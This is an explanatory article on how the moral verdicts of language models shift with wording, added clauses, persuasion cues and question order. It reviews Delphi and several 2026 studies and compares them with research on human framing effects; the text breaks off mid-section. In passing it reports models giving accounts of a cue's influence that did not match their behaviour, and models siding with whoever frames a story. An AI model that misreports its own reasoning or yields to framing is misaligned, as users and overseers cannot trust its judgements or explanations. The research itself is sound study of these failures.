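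To separate the two influences, a tester could ask about both halves of a minimal pair in every form of the question and compare the averages. In the bread example, the average with the hunger clause was 60%. If the average without it were 20%, the clause would have raised approval by 40 points, and the habits would have cancelled out. Delphi's yes/no mode would allow a similar check. The tester could enter "it is okay to eat babies if you are really hungry" and "it is wrong to eat babies if you are really hungry", then repeat both without the clause. If Delphi rejected both statements in a pair, as it did with two opposite claims about society's traditions in tests by Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır, the "okay" that The Verge reported would be poor evidence of what the model had learned about the act.

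Asking the model why it changed its answer would be less reliable. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* tested cues such as a user's stated preference or an emotional appeal. These cues sometimes pushed the models' choices in the opposite direction to the intended one. In 78% of the trials with a significant reverse effect, the model's account of the cue's influence did not match its behavior.

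### A filter acts on the answer

If a company uses a moral classifier to block requests, the cause of a wrong answer makes no difference to the person who made the request. A filter that asked the imaginary model "Do you approve? Answer yes or no" would reject the hungry bread thief 65% of the time, while one that asked "Do you oppose?" with the same options would reject him 15% of the time. The company might not notice that its choice of wording had made such a difference.

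The cause matters to whoever has to fix the filter. The company writes the question and can keep it fixed, so a tendency to answer "no" makes the filter stricter on close calls in a fairly predictable way. The company can measure this and correct for it, or ask the question in all four forms and send cases to a person when the answers disagree. But users write the description of the act, so a better question will not stop them from adding a clause about hunger or happiness.

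Any correction also needs regular checks, because habits differ between models and a model can change while its name stays the same. Between two rounds of Huang's data collection, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 began refusing to answer two dilemmas about a vet.

A company could instead train the model to give the same answer in every format, but this may not improve its judgement. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a model trained on moral arguments that it had scored itself. Reversing the order of the options flipped 14.3% of its verdicts on ambiguous dilemmas before training and 6.6% afterwards. But the trained model accepted the user's framing of a situation in 7.5% of cases, up from 5.2%. In disputes between two people, it still sided with whoever was telling the story about as often as before.

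## Whether current models separate relevant from irrelevant additions

A model that responds to reasons should change its verdict when an added clause justifies the act, and keep it when the clause is irrelevant or the case is only reworded, so a test needs additions of both kinds. Three studies from 2026 attempted such a test on models much newer than Delphi or GPT-3, though only one compared clearly relevant additions with clearly irrelevant ones.

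### Context that ought to count

In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) gave 22 models the kinds of added context that psychologists have found to change people's moral judgments. They were responding to *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, in which Haas and colleagues (2026) called for research on how models handle the many factors, moral and otherwise, that affect a decision.

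The dilemmas came from MoralChoice, an existing collection of hard cases. Each offers two actions, one of which breaks a common moral rule such as "do not kill" or "do your duty". GPT-4o drafted up to three variants of each dilemma, and the researchers reviewed them. The final set contained 302 base dilemmas, 269 variants about consequences, 138 about emotion and 178 about relationships.

In one base dilemma, a gang has taken hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader. The consequence variant adds that killing him could prevent innocent deaths and further crimes. The emotion variant adds a recording of the hostages' terrified screams. In the relationship variant, the hostages are your family.

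Each model answered each version 60 times, ten times for each combination of three question wordings and two orders of the actions. The share of answers that break the rule estimates the probability that the model breaks it. The *contextual preference shift* is this probability with the added context minus the probability without it. If a model chose to kill the leader in 18 of 60 answers about strangers and 27 of 60 about your family, the shift would be 0.45 − 0.30 = 0.15.

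An average shift says little about the number of flips. Here are three imaginary models, each tested on ten dilemmas:

| Change in the probability of breaking the rule | Average shift | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| From 0.10 to 0.20 in all ten | 0.10 | 0% |
| From 0.45 to 0.55 in all ten | 0.10 | 100% |
| From 0.20 to 0.80 in five, and from 0.80 to 0.20 in the other five | 0 | 100% |

Nearly all of the 22 real models shifted towards breaking the rule, most by an average of 0.05 to 0.15. Consequences had the largest effect across models, followed by emotion and relationships, but some models differed. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, responded more to emotion and relationships.

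Without the extra context, 19 of the 22 models usually kept to the rule. The strictest models shifted about as much as the others, so a good record on bare dilemmas doesn't show that a model will resist added context, though a sample of only 22 models could have hidden a moderate difference. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1 were decisive on the bare dilemmas and still reversed their choices often, so near ties don't explain all of the reversals.

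Sauter and Schirmer ran their main tests with step-by-step reasoning switched off, but switched it on for two models, GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-8B. Qwen's average shift for consequences fell from 0.175 to 0.116, while the other five averages moved by no more than 0.014. Two models are a small sample, but reasoning evidently doesn't always make a model less responsive to context.

It is less clear that the models were responding to reasons. The researchers tried to keep the outcomes the same and change only what the description emphasised. In the hostage case, the base version already implies that killing the leader will save innocent people. The consequence clause mostly repeats this reason and adds only a vague mention of further crimes, so someone who had weighed the hostages' lives properly the first time would have little reason to change their mind.

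The relationship variants do add a fact, and many people think we owe more to our families than to strangers. The models shifted on these variants even though they average only 1.5 words longer than the base dilemmas. This rules out the explanation that models simply become readier to act as the text grows, which the emotion variants left open because they are about a third longer than the base dilemmas.

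Every variant in Sauter and Schirmer's study favoured breaking the rule, and they acknowledge that they had no morally irrelevant variants for comparison. The study therefore shows that models change their verdicts when the context gives them some reason to, but not whether they would also do so after an irrelevant addition, such as a remark about the weather.

### Whether models and people shift on the same dilemmas

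Sauter and Schirmer also put 20 of the dilemmas to 132 people. Each person saw only one version of each dilemma, so nobody could compare the versions. On the base dilemmas, 56.8% of answers broke the rule. With a relationship added, 69% did, a shift of 12.2 percentage points. The shifts were 10.5 points for emotion and 8.3 points for consequences.

This is the reverse of the usual order in the models. Sauter and Schirmer suggest that models respond to reasons that the text spells out, while people respond more to feeling. But the survey is too small to establish the order. The 95% interval for consequences (0.04 to 0.13) lies almost entirely within the one for relationships (0.05 to 0.19). The instructions also told people to go with their gut feeling, which may have favoured emotion and family over calculation. Most respondents were Europeans under 35.

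A more demanding test is whether the dilemmas that moved people most also moved the models most. Sauter and Schirmer measured this with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. Averaged over the 22 models, their published correlations are about 0.20 for consequences, 0.13 for emotion and 0.18 for relationships. The highest single correlation, 0.61 for emotion, was for OpenHermes-2.5, a small model that matched people's preferences on only 35% of the base dilemmas. GPT-4o mini matched people on 65% of them, more than any other model, but its correlations ranged only from 0.28 to 0.50.

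Some of this mismatch is probably noise in the survey. If the 132 people were split evenly among four versions, about 33 judged each one, and the difference between two groups of that size can easily be off by 11 percentage points by chance. According to the published effect sizes, people's shifts varied across dilemmas with a standard deviation of about 11 points for consequences and 15 or 16 for emotion and relationships. The ranking of dilemmas by shift may therefore be little more than chance for consequences, in which case no model could match it well. The weak correlations are poor evidence that models and people weigh context differently, though they don't show that the two weigh it alike.

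The individual cases are easier to interpret. One is about whether to ban a controversial user from a social media platform. Stating the harm that a ban would prevent shifted people's choices moderately but completely reversed some models' choices. A mention of "sleepless nights and anxiety" also completely reversed the choices of models in the GPT-4 and Claude series. In another case, soldiers have orders to stand down while civilians are in danger. All three kinds of context changed people's choices a lot but barely changed the models', perhaps because training had taught the models to obey explicit instructions.

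Models also shifted their judgments in cases that people considered settled. For example, extra emotional detail about a life-and-death crisis made little difference to people, who already knew how bad it was. Sauter and Schirmer connect this with Kilov and colleagues' argument that models often fail to pick out the morally salient features of a case as people do. A model that gives a clause roughly the same weight wherever it appears would also be expected to shift in these cases.

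### Steering the model from inside

Developers might want to adjust a model that responds too much or too little to context. Sauter and Schirmer tried this on one model, Llama-3.1-8B, by changing its *activations*, the numbers the network computes as it processes text.

They ran the model on pairs of dilemmas with and without added context and computed the difference in activations for each pair. They then averaged these differences over 106 pairs, giving more weight to pairs in which the context had made rule-breaking more likely. This average gives a direction, s, in the space of possible activations. When the model processed a new dilemma with activations h, they replaced h with h + αs and rescaled the result to the length of h. A positive α should strengthen the effect of the context, and a negative α should weaken it.

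On 32 new dilemmas, each unit of α raised the shift by 0.022 for consequences, 0.026 for emotion and 0.017 for relationships. At α = 5, the fitted lines give shifts of about 0.20, 0.15 and 0.14. At α = −5, they give −0.02, −0.11 and −0.03, so the steering nearly cancelled the effects of consequences and relationships but reversed the effect of emotion. At that setting, the model was less willing to break a rule when given a vivid account of suffering than when given none. The steered model scored one to three percentage points lower on tests of general ability.

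Sauter and Schirmer conclude that they can control the model's sensitivity to context, but their directions may instead represent a general readiness to break the rule. When they applied the same directions to the base dilemmas, which had no added context, rule-breaking rose by 0.020 to 0.028 per unit of α, about as much as it did on the variants. That would not be surprising, since the pairs that counted most towards the directions were those in which the model had become readier to break the rule.

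The difference matters for anyone hoping to fix the hunger flip this way. Steering a model towards following rules would stop it from excusing murder, but might also stop it from excusing the theft of bread. A real reduction in sensitivity would not change the verdicts on the bare phrases.

### Edits that ought to make no difference

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva mostly tested edits meant to leave the moral conflict intact. They collected 2,939 posts from the forum "Am I the Asshole?", written between January and March 2025. Gemini 2.5 Flash made 11 edited versions of each post, and four other models judged the originals and the edits, giving 129,156 verdicts on edited posts.

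The models could blame the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or ask for more information. The study counts any change of label as a flip, even from blaming the narrator to blaming everyone, which leaves the narrator at fault. Only 58% of the changes moved the narrator from blamed to cleared or back, so counting only changes of side would give lower rates than these:

| Model | Surface edits | Point of view | Persuasion cues | Three identical runs disagreed |
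|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | 17.2% | 12.1% | 3.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1% | 22.8% | 10.7% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2% | 27.0% | 10.6% | 13.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.6% | 30.2% | 10.0% | 9.8% |
| All four | 7.5% | 24.3% | 10.8% | 8.3% |

The surface edits removed a sentence, changed a trivial detail or added an irrelevant one, such as a remark that the day was unusually warm. These edits changed 7.5% of verdicts, which Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude is within the 4% to 13% variation the models show when they judge the same text repeatedly.

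That comparison makes the models look better than they are. The last column gives the share of posts on which three runs were not unanimous, but the other columns compare a single verdict on the edited post with the most common verdict on the original. Three runs are more likely to disagree among themselves than a further run is to differ from their majority. Suppose a model chooses between two labels and picks the less likely one 10% of the time. Three runs will disagree 27% of the time, but a further run will differ from the majority only about 12% of the time. In general, with two labels, the second figure is between a third and two thirds of the first.

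For GPT-4.1, this puts the proper baseline at no more than about 2.6%, well below the 7.3% of verdicts that changed after surface edits. Claude's rate is also clearly above its baseline, Qwen's probably is, and DeepSeek's may not be. So irrelevant edits do seem to change verdicts, but only a few in every hundred. A few of the edits may also have been relevant. One removed the narrator's height, age and weight from a post about body image.

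Changing the point of view had a much larger effect. One version retold the post in the third person, calling the narrator "the main person", and changed 27.3% of verdicts. The other, which kept the first person but removed all references to Reddit and ended with a question such as "Am I at fault?", changed 21.3%. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva infer that the models treat the narrator's perspective as morally significant.

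But the posts were already in the first person, so the second version hardly altered the perspective and still produced most of the effect. Both versions also used different instructions and labels from the originals, such as "Main_At_Fault" instead of the forum's abbreviation YTA ("You're the Asshole"). The new labels may have changed many of these verdicts, or the models may have stopped predicting what that forum would say. Only the six-point difference between the two versions can be attributed to the third person with any confidence, and even that difference coincides with a change of labels.

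### Cues that plead for a verdict

The six persuasion cues are harder to classify, because some of them are evidence. Each added a statement about the narrator or the other party:

| Added statement | Intended effect | Verdicts changed |
|---|---|---|
| The narrator has acted like this before | Blame the narrator | 12.1% |
| Most people say the narrator was wrong | Blame the narrator | 11.6% |
| The narrator feels guilty | Blame the narrator | 10.5% |
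| The narrator did nothing wrong, in their own view | Clear the narrator | 11.0% |
| The other party always behaves like this | Clear the narrator | 10.6% |
| Everyone says the narrator was right | Clear the narrator | 9.1% |

Adding a history of similar behaviour changed the models' labels 12.1% of the time, and adding a feeling of guilt changed them 10.5% of the time. A model that tracked reasons would respond much more to the history, because only the history is a fact about what someone has done. The rates count label changes without checking whether each change was in a sensible direction, so the models may have performed better than the rates suggest. Still, the rates are no reason to think the models were separating evidence from rhetoric.

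Of the three cues that blamed the narrator, the report that most people blamed them had the largest effect, raising the share of verdicts against the narrator by 4.3 percentage points. Of the three that favoured the narrator, the claim that the other party always behaves badly worked best. The narrator's own claim of innocence had the opposite of its intended effect, raising the share of verdicts against them by 1.9 points.

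In one post, a man tried to talk his girlfriend out of drinking tea because caffeine makes her anxious. He ended by asking whether he was wrong to question her decision, and three of the four models said nobody was at fault. The edit replaced that question with a statement that he didn't think he had done anything wrong. Three models then blamed him, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet called him "paternalistic".

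A person might react the same way, since someone who asks whether he was wrong seems more open to his girlfriend's side. The editing instructions also told Gemini to remove anything that contradicted the new statement. In another post, Gemini deleted "I felt bad for blowing up", so the edited version lost a sign of remorse as well as gaining a claim of innocence. Either way, these models did not just agree with whatever the narrator said about himself, so a rule that they follow permissive phrases would predict the wrong result here.

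### The same post under different instructions

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also varied the instructions for 1,200 of the original and edited posts. In one set-up the verdict came before the explanation, and in another it came after. A third moved the instructions into the system message, a separate text that a developer supplies before the user's input. The verdicts from any two set-ups matched only 67.6% of the time.

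When the researchers gave the models a post with no instructions at all, the models mostly offered sympathy and practical advice. A second model sorted these replies into the five categories and found that only 9.2% blamed the narrator, down from 38.2% when the models had to give a verdict first. (The sorting is rough, because even two people agreed on only about two thirds of such replies.)

The researchers conclude that the instructions matter more than any change to the story. Their sample exaggerates the difference because it contains equal numbers of posts from four verdict categories. In the full collection, more than half of the verdicts blamed the other party, and these were by far the most stable. The sample therefore has a larger share of verdicts that change easily than the posts behind the 7.5% and 10.8% figures, and its verdicts would change more often under any treatment.

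Four models with extended reasoning did no better in a smaller test, where 19.4% of verdicts changed, but their written reasoning helped identify difficult posts. When the models checked or reconsidered their conclusion under all three sets of instructions, the verdicts agreed 37.9% of the time, compared with 76.2% when they never did.

### Weather and counterarguments

The most direct comparison is in *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs* (2026). Tennant, Henke and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, tested two Gemini models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 pro. These are the newest models in any of the three studies, though they now have successors.

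The researchers took 200 dilemmas, half about everyday life and half about choices an AI agent might face. In each simulated conversation, a user described the situation, gave one reason for an action and one against it, and then asked what to do. Some conversations also included irrelevant small talk about the weather. Others included a relevant addition, which another model wrote to count against the tested model's first answer. If the tested model had advised exposing a resort's unethical practices, for example, the user might reply that they had no WiFi and were leaving in two hours.

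There were 60 conversations per dilemma for each model, or 48,000 in all, covering every combination of two orders for the two reasons, two ways of spreading them over the conversation, three conditions for the user's own opinion and five kinds of addition (including versions in capital letters). A judge model rated the final advice from −1 ("definitely do not do it") to 1 ("definitely do it"). On a sample, its ratings exactly matched people's ratings 86% of the time.

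Mentioning the weather did not change any model's average rating. The relevant additions moved the average by as much as 0.66 in the everyday dilemmas, roughly the difference between "it depends" and recommending most of the action. Claude's average moved least, by up to 0.40. In the dilemmas about AI agents, it moved by only 0.15 when the new reason favoured the action, but it still responded to reasons against. This looks like caution, though the experiment can't show whether it was misplaced.

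Tennant and colleagues take this as evidence that the models ignore distractors, and it is the best evidence so far that recent models can tell a reason from a non-reason. But the test is easy, because a model could pass it by recognising a change of subject, without making any moral judgement. The talk about the weather comes in a separate message and isn't presented as relevant to the decision, whereas "If the sign says it's a giraffe" is part of the description of the act, where a reason would normally go.

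The average can also hide flips like those of the third imaginary model above. If small talk raised some verdicts and lowered others by the same amount, the average would not change.

Tennant and colleagues say that their relevant additions often mix moral and practical information. A lack of WiFi, for example, makes it harder to expose the resort, but it doesn't make exposing it less right. Part of the shift in verdicts may therefore reflect good practical advice rather than a change in moral judgment.

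Other irrelevant features did have an effect. When the user said at the start which action they favoured, GPT-5.4 pro and both Gemini models moved their final advice towards it by 0.04 to 0.13 on average, which is at most 6.5% of the scale and much less than they moved for a relevant addition. Claude's advice did not shift significantly. The order of the two reasons mattered more. Reversing it switched the advice between for and against in 13% to 22% of cases, usually in favour of whichever reason came last. The average effect of order was significant only when the two reasons came in separate messages.

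Tennant and colleagues ran the models at their least random setting and, because of the cost, did not repeat the runs with other random seeds. Even at that setting, commercial models can answer the same prompt differently from one run to the next, and a small difference in an early reply can change the rest of a conversation. Some of the 13% to 22% may therefore be variation between runs.

### Different measures, different cases

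The effects reported for relevant context (10%), a new point of view (24%) and the weather (zero) can't be compared directly because they are measured differently. Sauter and Schirmer report an average change in probability, van Nuenen and Sachdeva the share of labels that changed, and Tennant and colleagues an average movement on a two-point scale. As the three imaginary models show, an average shift of 0.10 can occur with a flip rate of zero or 100%.

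The experiments also differ in how debatable their original cases were. Both experiments with dilemmas used cases chosen because reasonable people might disagree about them. In many of the Reddit posts, one party is plainly to blame, and the verdicts on those posts rarely changed. A model with the same weakness in both settings would therefore change its verdict more often on the dilemmas.

In *Beyond Verdicts*, a survey of 69 papers that evaluate the moral competence of language models, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar found that almost all of them present cases in which the morally relevant features already stand out, which leaves the model less to work out. Only one paper had models extract those features from a raw stream of information. About a third tested whether models could weigh the relevant features of a case, and some of these did so only indirectly, by changing the scenario and checking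 whether the answer changed.

The conversations that Tennant and colleagues wrote have this weakness too, since the user states one reason for the action and one against. Reddit posts contain plenty of irrelevant detail, but the narrator has still decided what to include. A model that handles reasons well when someone has picked them out might do worse at finding them in a long email thread.

### Grave acts and weak reasons

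None of the three experiments reproduces the hunger case, in which a real reason is far too weak to justify the act. To test for that failure, a researcher would have to vary the clause's relevance and the act's gravity together.

Sauter and Schirmer come closest to testing this, because they report average shifts for each moral rule. Consequence clauses made models 0.101 more likely to kill, 0.105 more likely to break the law, 0.127 more likely to break a promise and 0.058 more likely to deceive. The shifts for killing and lawbreaking were nearly equal, so there is no sign here that context matters less for more serious rules. But the dilemmas give strong reasons for killing, such as saving hostages, and a model that weighed those reasons well might shift just as much. A clause giving a weak reason to kill, such as job creation, would have been a better test.

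A better test would keep the hunger clause fixed while making the act worse, but the shifts in approval alone could mislead. Suppose adding that the thief is really hungry raises a model's probability of approving the theft of bread from 0.20 to 0.65, and the same clause about a killer raises its probability of approving a killing for food from 0.01 to 0.07. The shifts of 0.45 and 0.06 look like a sensible response to the difference in gravity.

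A model that gave hunger the same weight in both cases would produce these numbers. In the S-shaped formula from the worked example about surface cues, the clause adds 2.0 to the score each time, but that barely raises the killing's probability of approval, which starts so close to zero. The researcher should therefore compare the changes in the score, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of approval. If the clause adds about 2.0 for the theft and close to nothing for the killing, the model gives hunger a different weight depending on the act. If it adds 2.0 to both, the verdict on the killing holds only because its score started so low, and a longer list of weak excuses might still flip it.

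## Whether people's verdicts are steadier

A model trained on people's judgements may change its verdict because people change theirs. If many of the crowdworkers who condemn an act would accept it after a small change of wording, a model that changes its verdict at the same point has learned how people judge, so the change doesn't show a lack of understanding. Models do learn some human patterns of this kind. *A moral Turing test* compared 30 people with two versions of GPT-3.5. People were more reluctant to sacrifice one person for several when they would have to push the victim themselves, and the models' answers showed the same pattern.

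### Three ways in which verdicts vary

People's verdicts can vary because individuals change their minds, because people disagree with one another, or because the average shifts. Suppose that three groups of 100 people judge two versions of a case:

| Group | Accept version 1 | Accept version 2 | People who change their verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| B | 60 | 60 | 40 |
| C | 60 | 40 | 20 |

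Group A is divided, but nobody in it changes their verdict. In group B, 20 people switch in each direction, so the 40 changes cancel out in the average. In group C, 20 people switch in the same direction, which reverses the majority verdict. Two people chosen at random from any group will disagree about version 1 roughly 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), regardless of how steady their verdicts are.

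Most experiments show each person only one version, as Sauter and Schirmer's survey of 132 people did. Such an experiment would detect the change in group C but could not distinguish group A from group B.

The closest human equivalent of a model flipping between two versions of a case is one person changing their verdict after the same edit. These human changes need to be compared with a baseline, because people may answer the same question differently on different days. *The (un)reliability of moral judgments* calls this the simplest case of unreliable judgement. The majority verdict also matters for a classifier like Delphi, which predicts what its annotators would say. If an added clause changes most people's verdict, as in group C, the classifier ought to flip.

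Disagreement between people shows how close a case is, though it doesn't excuse a flip. If 55 people in 100 condemn an act, an edit reverses the majority by changing the minds of six of them, but if 95 condemn it, the edit has to change 46.

### Changing one word in the question

O’Hara, Sinnott-Armstrong and Sinnott-Armstrong (2010), in *Wording effects in moral judgments*, tested how much the choice of moral term matters. They gave 740 adults in the United States 15 short stories about morally ambiguous behaviour. After each story, people rated their agreement with a statement such as "turning the train was wrong", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 9 (strongly agree). Each person saw only one of four adjectives throughout, and for half of them the word "morally" came before it. The averages were:

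| Adjective | All 15 stories | Victimless offences | Disgusting acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 5.81 | 6.17 | 4.00 |
| Inappropriate | 5.80 | 6.31 | 4.10 |
| Forbidden | 5.59 | 6.17 | 3.41 |
| Blameworthy | 5.45 | 5.60 | 3.42 |

Across all the stories, the largest gap between adjectives was 0.36 points, and the choice of adjective explained about 2% of the variation in answers. Adding "morally" lowered the average by 0.19. The researchers found no wording effects in the stories about deceit, about harm and offence, or about good and bad luck.

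The order of the stories sometimes mattered more. People judged three versions of the runaway trolley problem, in which someone can save several people but one other person dies as a result. Their average disapproval was 3.73 when the version with a side track came first and 4.90 when it came last.

O'Hara and colleagues conclude that wording changed the strength of people's verdicts but not the verdicts themselves, because the average ratings for victimless and disgusting acts stayed on the same side of the midpoint. Stable averages don't show that each person's verdict was stable. Each person answered with only one adjective, and individual answers varied widely, so some people might have crossed the midpoint if the adjective had changed. The adjectives also differ in meaning. Someone who thinks an act was wrong but excusable should agree more strongly that it was wrong than that it was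 blameworthy.

### How often framing reverses a verdict

A *framing effect* is a change in people's judgements caused by a morally irrelevant feature of how someone presents a case, such as its wording or its place in a series. Demaree-Cotton (2016) estimates in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?* that even where experiments have found such effects, about 80% of people would give the same verdict under the other frame.

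Demaree-Cotton reviews one experiment about a seller who lies about a defect in his car. People judged three versions of the lie, in which the buyer was a stranger, an acquaintance or a friend. Of those who read about the stranger first, 88% rated lying to the friend as worse than lying to the stranger, compared with 66% of those who read about the friend first. From this difference, she infers that 22% of people would have answered differently in the other order.

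This inference assumes that nobody moves against the general trend. If some people do, as in group B, more than 22% change their answer. The share could be as high as 46% if the 12% who saw no difference in one order were entirely different people from the 34% who saw none in the other. The share of people who would change their answer is therefore between 22% and 46%.

Her average of 20% also covers only statistically significant effects, of which there are 30. Her review lists 12 more comparisons in which researchers found no significant effect, and including their raw differences would lower the average to about 16%. Most of the experiments changed the order of cases rather than their wording, and many asked whether one act was worse than another, which is not quite the same as asking for a verdict on either act.

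Some of the larger effects came from replacing a named character with "you". Demaree-Cotton doubts that the change is irrelevant, since readers know more about their own motives and abilities than about those of a stranger called Jim. People who test models face the same difficulty in deciding which edits only change the wording.

McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021), in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, object to the 80% figure because a difference between two groups does not measure the chance that a particular person's verdict depends on the frame. They combined 146 experiments, with 49,564 participants in total, that compared descriptions in terms of gains with descriptions in terms of losses. In the best-known example, a disease threatens 600 people, and participants choose between a gamble and a programme with a certain outcome. When the proposal was described as saving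 200 people, 72% chose the programme, but only 22% chose it when the same outcome was described as 400 people dying.

In experiments that compared separate groups, the average effect was d = 0.50, so the frame moved the average answer by half of the standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers are spread. McDonald and colleagues put the effect at 0.22 after correcting for journals' tendency to publish larger effects. If opinions follow a bell curve and people start out evenly divided, an effect of 0.50 would move about 19% of people from one side to the other, and an effect of 0.22 would move about 9%.

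The larger figure is close to Demaree-Cotton's estimate, but the two reviews cover rather different effects. About 85% of the effects that McDonald and colleagues collected come from the disease problem or variants of it. Demaree-Cotton left out the original problem because participants say which programme they favour, not whether either is wrong. Neither review covers added clauses.

Only experiments that ask the same person twice can count individual flips directly, but they are rarer. McDonald and colleagues found 19 such articles, compared with 86 that used separate groups. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong argue in *Moral framing effects within subjects* that comparisons between groups cannot accurately measure the extent of framing effects, and they tested four types on the same people. In six studies with 719 people, reported in *Moral preference reversals*, Landy and colleagues found that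 changing how they asked the question could reverse which of two acts seemed worse. When people rated the acts separately, directly killing one person to save many seemed worse than indirectly killing one to save a few. The order reversed when people compared the acts side by side, including when the same people made both judgements.

So people's verdicts on hard cases are not perfectly steady. A reversal rate of 20% would be similar to the 13% to 22% that Tennant and colleagues found in recent models by changing the order of two reasons. But they reordered reasons within one conversation, while most of the human studies reordered separate stories, so the similar numbers don't show that people and models are equally steady.

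### The same dilemmas for people and models

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compares people with language models directly. Its first study gave 22 dilemmas to a representative sample of 285 Americans and to four models that are now old: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. Thirteen of the dilemmas concerned matters such as assisted suicide and whistleblowing, according to *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* (Dolan, 2025). The other nine set self-interest against the common good, for example over saving water during a drought. One further study gave reworded dilemmas to 474 people, and another gave everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit to 491.

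The models leaned towards "no" much more than people did. The everyday dilemmas came in opposite forms, such as whether it was wrong to do something and whether it was wrong not to. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives an average difference between "yes" and "no" of 4.6 percentage points for people and 9.8 to 33.7 points for the four models, or about two to seven times as much. In later tests, Huang traced the largest leans of this kind mostly to the word "no" and its position, and people answering similar questions seem much less affected by either.

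These figures are shifts in averages for both people and models, so they are comparable, but they don't count individual flips.

Cheung and colleagues also found a bias towards inaction. In the moral dilemmas of the first study, both people and models showed this bias, but it was stronger in the models. In questions about helping others, such as whether to leave a job you hate but that benefits many people, people chose the altruistic option about half the time whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it meant acting, but 99.25% of the time when it meant carrying on as before.

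Many people believe that doing harm is worse than allowing it, so preferring inaction is not always a mistake. But it is harder to defend answering "no" to both a question and its opposite.

The last study looked for the source of the biases by comparing three versions of Llama 3.1. The version Meta tuned as a chatbot had both biases, while a version without this tuning and Centaur, a version tuned on data from psychology experiments, had neither. If the models had copied people's answering habits, the versions trained on ordinary text or experimental data should have shown the biases too. Cheung and colleagues conclude that chatbot tuning probably introduced them. They tested only one family of models, but the result is good evidence that some flips do not come from people's verdicts. Chatbot tuning doesn't explain Delphi's flips, because Delphi's developers trained it on moral judgements,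 not as a chatbot.

### How far people disagree about one case

Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) measured disagreement in everyday cases using the Moral Dilemma Dataset, which they introduced in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*. The dataset contains 1,618 dilemmas from "Am I the Asshole?" and 51,776 human verdicts, about 32 per dilemma. They scored consensus on each dilemma from 0.5 (maximum disagreement) to 1 (unanimity).

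The researchers asked each model for as many verdicts on a dilemma as people had given, then compared the share of verdicts that found the behaviour acceptable. The models' shares differed from people's by an average of 25 percentage points for the best GPT models, 28 for the Claude models and 22 for a mixture of models. The shares were close when at least 90% of people agreed with each other. On the most divided dilemmas, the gap was about 34 points for the GPT models and 30 for the mixture, because models often gave the same verdict nearly every time.

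Part of this pattern comes from how the gap is measured. Two random groups of 32 people from an evenly divided population would differ by about 10 points on average, compared with 4 points if 95% of the population agreed. A model that always gave the majority verdict would be 5 points off when 95% of people agreed and 50 points off when they were evenly divided. The growing gap doesn't show that models judge divided cases badly, because a single person who had made up their mind would score just as poorly.

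In these tests, the models varied less from run to run than people varied among themselves, which makes them a poor substitute for a crowd. But the researchers repeated the same text, so the tests don't show whether the verdicts stay the same when the text is edited. A model can give one verdict in all 32 runs, then the opposite verdict in all 32 runs after someone adds a clause.

The people and the models also read different texts. To stop the models from recognising the posts, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini retell them and kept only the 7.2% that it no longer identified as coming from the forum. Readers of the two versions mostly gave the same answers to questions about the main facts, but small details may have changed. The human verdicts may also understate how much people disagree, because they come from people who chose to comment on an English-language forum and could read other replies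 first.

### When nearly everyone should agree

None of these studies compared people's verdicts on "eating babies" with and without the clause about hunger, and there seems to be no published human comparison for phrases of this kind. People would presumably condemn both versions almost unanimously. Demaree-Cotton supports this expectation by noting that research outside ethics has found little or no effect of framing on strongly held attitudes and extreme cases, while most experiments on moral framing use dilemmas chosen for their difficulty. She acknowledges that the pattern still needs to be tested in clear moral cases.

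The bell curve shows why a frame would matter less here. An effect of d = 0.50 lowers the share of people who condemn an act from 50% to 31%, but if the share starts at 99%, the same effect lowers it only to about 97%. A model that copied the majority would change its verdict only in the first case.

O'Hara and colleagues included a story about cannibalism, but they classed it as a victimless offence, so presumably nobody in it killed for food. The average ratings in their 16 experimental groups ranged from 4.24 to 6.25, with 5 as the midpoint of the scale. Only the two groups asked whether the act was "blameworthy", without "morally", averaged below 5. With roughly 46 people in each group and widely spread answers, those two results could be due to chance. But people were clearly far from unanimous about cannibalism without a victim. If people are nearly unanimous about eating babies, it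 must be largely because they assume somebody kills the babies.

The closest human evidence on grave acts with weak excuses comes from Albrecht and colleagues. All ten of their raters condemned shoving children into traffic, despite the excuse that it would teach them road safety. But ten people are too few to establish near-unanimity. If a quarter of the population accepted the excuse, there would still be about a 6% chance that a random group of ten included nobody who did.

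A survey of 300 people would be much more informative. If none of them accepted the act, the true share of people who accept it would probably be below 1%. But a few people would accept almost anything by clicking carelessly. O'Hara and colleagues estimated from response times that as many as 100 of their participants may have rushed. Researchers should therefore ask the same people about both versions, some time apart and mixed with ordinary questions. They should also repeat some phrases unchanged to measure how often people contradict themselves anyway. If 2% accepted eating babies both with and without the clause, a classifier that changed from "wrong" to "okay" could not be reproducing their judgments.

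## Whether new examples or explicit rules stop the flips

If nearly everyone condemns eating babies with or without the clause about hunger, a classifier that flips on the clause has made an error. Delphi's developers tried to repair such errors by training the model on new labelled examples and, in a separate project, by combining it with explicit moral rules. A repair can also help show why the verdicts flipped, but only if it is tested on more than the famous phrases.

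### Telling a cure from a patch

Suppose developers retrain a classifier on phrases that join five weak excuses, including "if you are really hungry", to twenty grave acts, all labelled "wrong". They then measure flip rates on minimal pairs that they kept out of the training data. The last three columns of this invented table give three possible results:

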